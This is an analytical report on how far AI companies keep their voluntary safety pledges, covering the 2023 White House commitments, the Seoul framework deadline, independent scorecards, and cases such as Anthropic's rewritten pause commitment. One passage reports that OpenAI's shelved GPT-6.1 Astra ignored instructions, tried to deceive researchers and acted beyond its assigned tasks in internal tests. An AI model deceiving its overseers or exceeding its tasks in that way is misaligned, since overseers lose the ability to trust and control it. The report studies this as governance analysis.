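King and Lenox's example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute inspected its members' plants and twice gave its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox point out that the institute had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the regulator was a "gorilla in the closet". The leading AI companies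 are also few, but they compete fiercely, and their closest equivalent to that regulator is the European Commission.

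## How AI companies score against their pledges

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions. Researchers who score AI companies on their safety promises have no comparable data. They rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish, which limits what they can conclude.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, is the most thorough attempt to score AI companies against their pledges. It covers all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, then searched for anything relevant that each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company got a point for each indicator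 that its documents showed it had met, and no point if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments.

One indicator comes from a promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The White House text does not explain what empowering a team involves, so the researchers required each company to identify such a team and to show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of the process for launching a model, and had authorized their teams to use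 a full range of tools against malicious users. Each earned one point, which added 3.3 percentage points to its score. OpenAI missed this point and four others, and scored 25 out of 30, or 83.3%.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon and Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43.3%, Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 36.7% | 42.9% |
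| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

The overall average is about 52%, as the journal's abstract page states. The article itself gives 54% in one place and 53.3% in another, but the 16 scores it lists average 52.5%. It also gives the September group's average as 44.6%, but the listed scores average 42.9%. These errors don't change the findings.

Both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to publish before the cutoff, so lack of time does not explain the gap between them. The researchers suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this, because the company signed with the first group but did no better than the weakest companies in the September group. The other six early signatories, which were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Signing early therefore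 probably mattered less than being a large developer with safety staff and a habit of publishing their work.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The article's text also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' scores. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models, and all of them have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean poor security. Still, each of the three indicators had been publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

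The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and similar ways of identifying AI-generated content. Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Palantir, a data analysis company, earned four of its 11 points under this commitment. The researchers were stricter about the security of model weights, where a company with few models of its own could still score zero. They concluded that future commitments should be tailored to what each company does.

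### Why a high score may not mean a kept promise

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that kept the other seven but said nothing about them would have scored badly. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that companies making such prominent public promises should be willing to show how they are keeping them.

A company can also earn a point for any constructive step that meets the researchers' minimum standard, even if its other behavior undermines the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

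They also excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This treats companies equally, but it means that no exposé can lower a score. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, and *Fortune*'s report that its safety team never received the promised computing power could not have changed that. A point also doesn't show that a good arrangement lasted. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the cutoff.

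Companies did not always earn a point by saying they had kept a commitment. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as evidence that it had kept its commitment on vulnerabilities. The researchers gave it no credit because it had not specified that the program covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing details of its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

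Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they probably would have done so anyway to sell their products. The researchers suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done differently because of it.

### How many companies met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because outsiders can see whether each of the 20 signatories published a safety framework by the February 2025 deadline. A month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 companies, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories had published on time. xAI's was still a draft. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. The other six had published nothing.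 They were Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still named the same 12 companies in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight signatories without a framework, most of them not Chinese. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published one in June 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have given regulators an unpublished framework, but in Seoul it promised to publish one.

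How many companies kept their pledge depends on what counts as a framework. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published something by March 2025, but The Midas Project (2025) judged in February that only six had fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among those it failed. The highest grade it gave was a B-, to Anthropic, and it found the thresholds for unacceptable risk vague in every framework.

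The signatories also made a less noticed promise to explain any change of approach in public updates, "including their reasons" (text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). At least some of them seem to have broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification.

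### The independent scorecards

The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas such as risk assessment and governance. They also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the areas they knew about and decided individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas into an overall score, where 4 is an A.

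| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Signed but not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | Never signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Published |
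| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Never signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Signed but not published |

These grades do not measure whether a company kept its promises. Z.ai broke its Seoul promise and still ranked above DeepSeek, which had made no such promise. The four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The grades do not show this, but it was the headline finding of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

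The institute could not verify most of what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful. For instance, it relied on Anthropic's own answer to the questionnaire when it stated that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice. The choice of indicators also partly reflects the institute's goals. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 call, organized by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence. A company could decline both without breaking any commitment.

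SaferAI, a French nonprofit, examines only the published frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, checked 12 of them against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a practice it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary one (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use. These figures date from December 2025, and some may be out of date because SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

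A low score from SaferAI means that a company promised little, not that it broke a promise. But Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and concluded that this wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

The third scorecard, led by researchers at Stanford, measures openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose, including information about training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That probably overstates the decline, because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, but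 the 2025 score used the new criteria.

IBM scored highest of the 13 companies (Stanford University, 2025), yet it is one of the eight that never published the safety framework they promised in Seoul. It also scored zero for weight security in the White House study. A company can be open about its training data and still have no published plan for a catastrophe, so a good score on one scorecard is weak evidence that it has kept its other promises.

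Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, were considerably more transparent than the rest. There were only four such companies, but the finding fits the theory that companies behave better when their customers care and can check. A bank's lawyers will ask what went into a model before the bank buys it, but few people who use a free chatbot will.

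### Whether definite, visible or cheap promises do better

We might expect companies to keep a promise more often if it is definite, if outsiders can see a breach, and if keeping it requires little of them. This table makes a rough comparison. The number of companies comes from the White House study, but the last two columns are only rough judgments.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | Would a breach be visible? | Likely cost |
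|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | Yes | Low |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Yes | Low |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 | Yes | Low |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | Rarely | Moderate |
| Test for every risk on the White House's list | 2 | Partly | High |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 | No | High |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 | Yes | Low |

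Most of the table fits the expectation. All 16 companies, for example, got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which the researchers accepted as enough. But no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which should be cheap and easy to publicize. Eight companies also scored zero on bug bounties, even though these cannot work unless outsiders know about them.

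The Seoul promise is harder for the theory to explain. It was definite, anyone could see a breach, and a short document is easy for a large company to produce, but 40% of the signatories did not keep it. Most of the companies that failed were not among the leading developers, so they may have had less reason to fear criticism. The companies that did publish kept the visible part of the promise, but their wording left them plenty of discretion.

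Companies may have scored badly on insider threats because the work is expensive, or because they did it but didn't disclose it. A study of public documents would give the same result either way.

The effect of definite wording is even harder to isolate, because the researchers had to supply definitions where the White House had not. How well a company appears to have kept a vague promise can therefore depend on how strict the definition is. More than two companies would probably have passed if the researchers had required only a trust and safety team.

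Scorers reached different conclusions about OpenAI's bug bounty. In July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told the news site Transformer that the program broke OpenAI's White House commitment because it excluded problems with the company's models (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). He thought the commitment was so vague that other companies' bounties technically complied despite leaving out important safety problems. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, whose cutoff was five months later, gave OpenAI full marks for bounties. OpenAI may have changed the program in between, or Wang and colleagues may have read the commitment more generously.

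Clear numbers do not guarantee a good safety policy. In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI got 57% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, while Anthropic got 7%. Of five companies, only xAI got any credit for giving both the probability and the severity of harm as numbers. A year later, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI had no procedure connecting them to decisions about model releases.

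The White House Accord will soon allow a slightly better comparison, because the same six companies agreed to all its deadlines on the same day. Researchers could compare the companies' record on hiring auditors with their record on minimum internal standards, which is harder to see.

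## What companies did when keeping a promise was costly

Companies can earn most points on a scorecard easily. Keeping a promise is harder when it means giving up scarce chips, holding back a finished model or halting a training run. AI companies have faced a handful of such choices in public since 2023. They broke some promises and rewrote others, and they made some of their most careful decisions without having promised to.

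### OpenAI's promise of computing power

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on controlling superhuman AI. Keeping that promise would take chips that OpenAI also needed to train new models and run ChatGPT.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1–2%. That figure may not be directly comparable with the promised fifth, because OpenAI kept acquiring chips, and a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would have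 been a smaller share of what it had a year later.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment. Sam Altman had already responded to Leike's public criticism of the company's priorities by agreeing that it had a lot more to do. OpenAI could have disputed what it had promised, because one person told Fortune, as Quartz noted, that the company never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. It could also have counted safety research by other teams, since it had pledged the chips to a problem rather than to a particular team.

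Outsiders could not have settled either point, because OpenAI does not publish how it divides its computing power. They learned of the shortfall only because staff talked to reporters. The pledge gave nobody a right to complain, and OpenAI faced no penalty.

### Two late documents

Google may have broken two pledges to report publicly on its models. In 2023 it told the White House that it would publish a report on each significant new model, and in Seoul it agreed to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and risks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this violated both pledges.

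Google first answered that the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. This is a poor excuse because anyone could use the model for free. In mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page model card. A spokesperson told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments, and Google said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist, called the card's safety information "meager".

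Google's second answer is stronger, since neither pledge set a deadline for the report. But a safety report is much less useful once the public has the model. Writing six pages takes a company like Google almost no effort. Delaying the launch until they were ready might have meant giving up three weeks of being ahead of its competitors, and that was probably the main sacrifice required to keep the promise on time.

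That August, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in a letter that PauseAI published and Fortune (2025) reported. The letter had no legal force. Google maintained that it was honoring the commitments but confirmed to *Time* that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute the model only after releasing it. A similar case arose in early 2026, when Google updated its Deep Think system and cited its evaluation of an earlier model. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

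xAI's promise did have a date. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline, and undertook to finish it by 10 May. The Midas Project noticed when that day passed without a final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The company gave no official explanation, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*. The finished framework is dated 20 August, 102 days late.

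In July, between those dates, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, told critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. A final framework in May would have given outsiders a standard for judging Grok 4, so the delay may have benefited xAI beyond giving it more time to draft. Even the August document describes thresholds and procedures that xAI (2025) "may utilize".

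The next version of the framework is dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and states that the company complies with that law (xAI, 2025). xAI met the state's deadline after missing its own by more than three months. The second deadline was easier because xAI already had a finished document to adapt, but the company also risked a fine if it missed the deadline.

### How Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause

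The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). The policy was organized around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

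Anthropic amended the policy eight times in under three years. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists every version.

| Version | In force from | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three; Anthropic must make a positive case that a model is well short of a danger threshold |
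| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security at level ASL-3 no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unconditional commitment to pause; adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
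| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public version |

Some changes strengthened the rules. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trustees a power they had lacked. But Anthropic sometimes responded to breaking a rule by loosening it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The same update doubled the interval between evaluations. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its staff to rush, which is plausible. The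 lapses were minor, and outsiders would probably never have discovered them on their own.

Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

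Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research is doubling the pace of progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

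The two situations don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case Anthropic has not committed to delay, although it writes that it would strongly consider pausing anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so this case may well be the usual one. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

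### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that they are safe, but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory trials with people take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped in 2023, when it expected dangerous capabilities to prompt joint action.

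Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to meet the policy's higher standards. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its unfinished higher levels loosely enough to pass them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company was blunter, citing "heightened competition".

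According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Employees had reportedly told people in private that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. If so, Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on a constraint that it later removed.

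The critics are right about competition, but Anthropic has a stronger argument about testing. It could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests would be, whereas competition was foreseeable. A promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, so one that lapses then offers little protection.

Anthropic made the change openly and noted that the situation it feared, having to stop while others continued, had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the commitment before it had put the company at a disadvantage. The current policy requires Anthropic to publish any new version by the day that version takes effect, so critics may have no chance to object beforehand. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares that autumn, despite any trust it lost in February.

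### Clauses about rivals

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already contained exceptions for what other developers did, and these grew wider over time. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Since February 2026, the policy has contained no unconditional duty that would need an exception.

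In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

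The argument for these clauses, that a safeguard achieves little if a criminal can use a competitor's model, often holds for misuse. It is much less convincing for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds a second danger. The clauses also give the least careful company considerable influence, because its release could loosen the rules at several others.

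Still, stating in advance when a promise lapses is more honest than making a firm promise and later withdrawing it, and with OpenAI's condition about public acknowledgment, outsiders would at least know when the promise had lapsed. No company appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. Anthropic's current policy also has a clause that can add to its obligations. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, though it doesn't necessarily have to delay anything.

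### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These included tighter security for the model's weights and filters on users' prompts and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, although it had not established that it was.

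Anthropic's own policy required the decision, though the company presented it as a precaution. Since October 2024 the policy had required the company to show that a model was well short of a threshold before releasing it under weaker safeguards, and Anthropic could not show this for the new model. This is probably the best example of a voluntary policy changing what a company did. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters, and that some other companies have since adopted similar ones.

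The example has two weaknesses. Anthropic later described the costs as "reasonable", so following the rule did not require a great sacrifice. And version 2.2, which narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop, took effect eight days before the launch. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters rather than a thief on its staff. That may be correct, but the timing suggests the company was also adjusting the standard to what it could meet.

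### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, it confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

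OpenAI gave up a good deal by shelving the model, which Gangwar describes as a major expected improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. But OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models that month and announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it always had a strong product. It also had commercial reasons for caution, since few businesses want an agent that lies to them and California was investigating the company over the attack on Hugging Face.

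No published rule clearly required the decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on whether a model could contribute to severe harm, and it sets no minimum standard for honesty or obedience. OpenAI evidently had an internal standard and deserves credit for applying it. But if the company had lowered that standard and released the model, outsiders could not have known.

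### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. The company had decided that it needed a higher standard of alignment and security, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Separately, the company paused general releases of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release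 of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Estimates of the training delay's effect differ widely. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as setting back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though they thought this figure was slightly too low. They expected a much larger effect from a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in its own AI research. They estimated that this wait, if the company kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

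One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick, but neither could check. Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), which suggests that investors did not see it as bad news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but a delay that reassures customers and officials may recover part of its cost.

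In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as voluntary, and the standard behind it was new. Anthropic was therefore using the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April, rather than carrying out an earlier promise. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the record mixed, with Anthropic sometimes doing the right thing when it required a sacrifice and sometimes not.

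Pressure from staff may have mattered more than any written policy. Earlier in 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training around that time, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

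### Which promises broke

| Case | Written rule beforehand? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost of compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | Yes, with an unclear schedule | No | High | Not kept, according to staff |
| Google's model card | Yes, with no deadline | Yes | Low, unless the launch had to wait | About three weeks late |
| xAI's framework | Yes, with a date | Yes | Low | 102 days late |
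| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Yes | Partly | Possibly very high | Withdrawn before it applied |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Yes | Partly | Moderate | Kept |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | None known | No | A delayed product | Model shelved |
| Anthropic's training delay | No | No | Disputed | Training postponed |

xAI missed the most definite promise in the table, which was also easy to keep and to check, so vague wording does not explain the breaches. Companies seem to have been more likely to make good on a broken promise when the breach was visible. Google and xAI produced their documents after people complained, while OpenAI's team never got the fifth of the company's computing power it was promised. With only three cases this could be chance, and a document is also much easier to supply late than that much computing power.

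Companies have mostly amended their most demanding promise, which was to stop building more powerful models. The four companies that rank highest on the Future of Life Institute's index have all done so. No company is known to have trained a model while its own policy required a pause. This fits the theory that a closely watched company would rather change a rule than break it. But companies announce their amendments and hide their breaches, so a simple count will always overstate how common amendments are relative to breaches.

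No known rule required two of the three decisions to hold back or add safeguards. Executives who care about safety, or worry about lawsuits and staff, can evidently accept a delay they never promised. That is welcome, but the public can't rely on different executives to make the same choice.

These cases are also a skewed sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of costly promises companies keep. Journalists look for broken promises, and companies publicize their own sacrifices. Small delays, such as a launch slipping by four days because a required test ran late, usually go unreported, though they may be the most common way a policy works.

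Anthropic's current policy requires the company to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. If every large developer did this and published the results, researchers could count the promises that companies kept quietly as well as the ones that made the news.
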